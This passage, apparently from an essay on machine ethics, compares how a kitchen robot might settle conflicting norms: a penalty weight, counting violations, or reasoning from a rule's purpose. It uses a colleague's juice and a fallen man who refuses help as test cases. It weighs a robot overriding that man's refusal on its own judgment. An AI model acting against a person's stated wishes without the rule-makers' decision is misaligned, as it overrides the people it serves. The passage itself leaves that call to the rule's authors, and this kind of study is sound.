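When Ana is ill and the robot has both norms, giving her the juice breaks one norm and refusing breaks the other. The violations are equal, so the robot's choice depends on the 30 points.

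Several methods get both days right, but each depends on a different condition. The penalty works only because it is between 4 and 30. At 3 the robot would hand over the juice whenever Ana was thirsty, and at 40 it would let her collapse. Minimising violations works if someone has included the norm about illness, which the robot might never learn by watching because colleagues rarely fall ill in the kitchen. Reasoning from the purpose of the shelf needs no extra norm, but the robot has to judge that Carla would much rather lose her juice than have Ana collapse.

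The man who refuses help after a fall is a harder case, because the norm that forbids calling for help protects the same person who needs it. If the robot does as he says, it leaves him on the floor, but if it follows a principle against harm, it may call an ambulance for someone who only wanted a minute to catch his breath. During the four minutes when it may not call, it can ask whether he is in pain and see whether he can stand. If he can't stand and keeps refusing help, the people who wrote the rule have to decide whether his refusal should still count.
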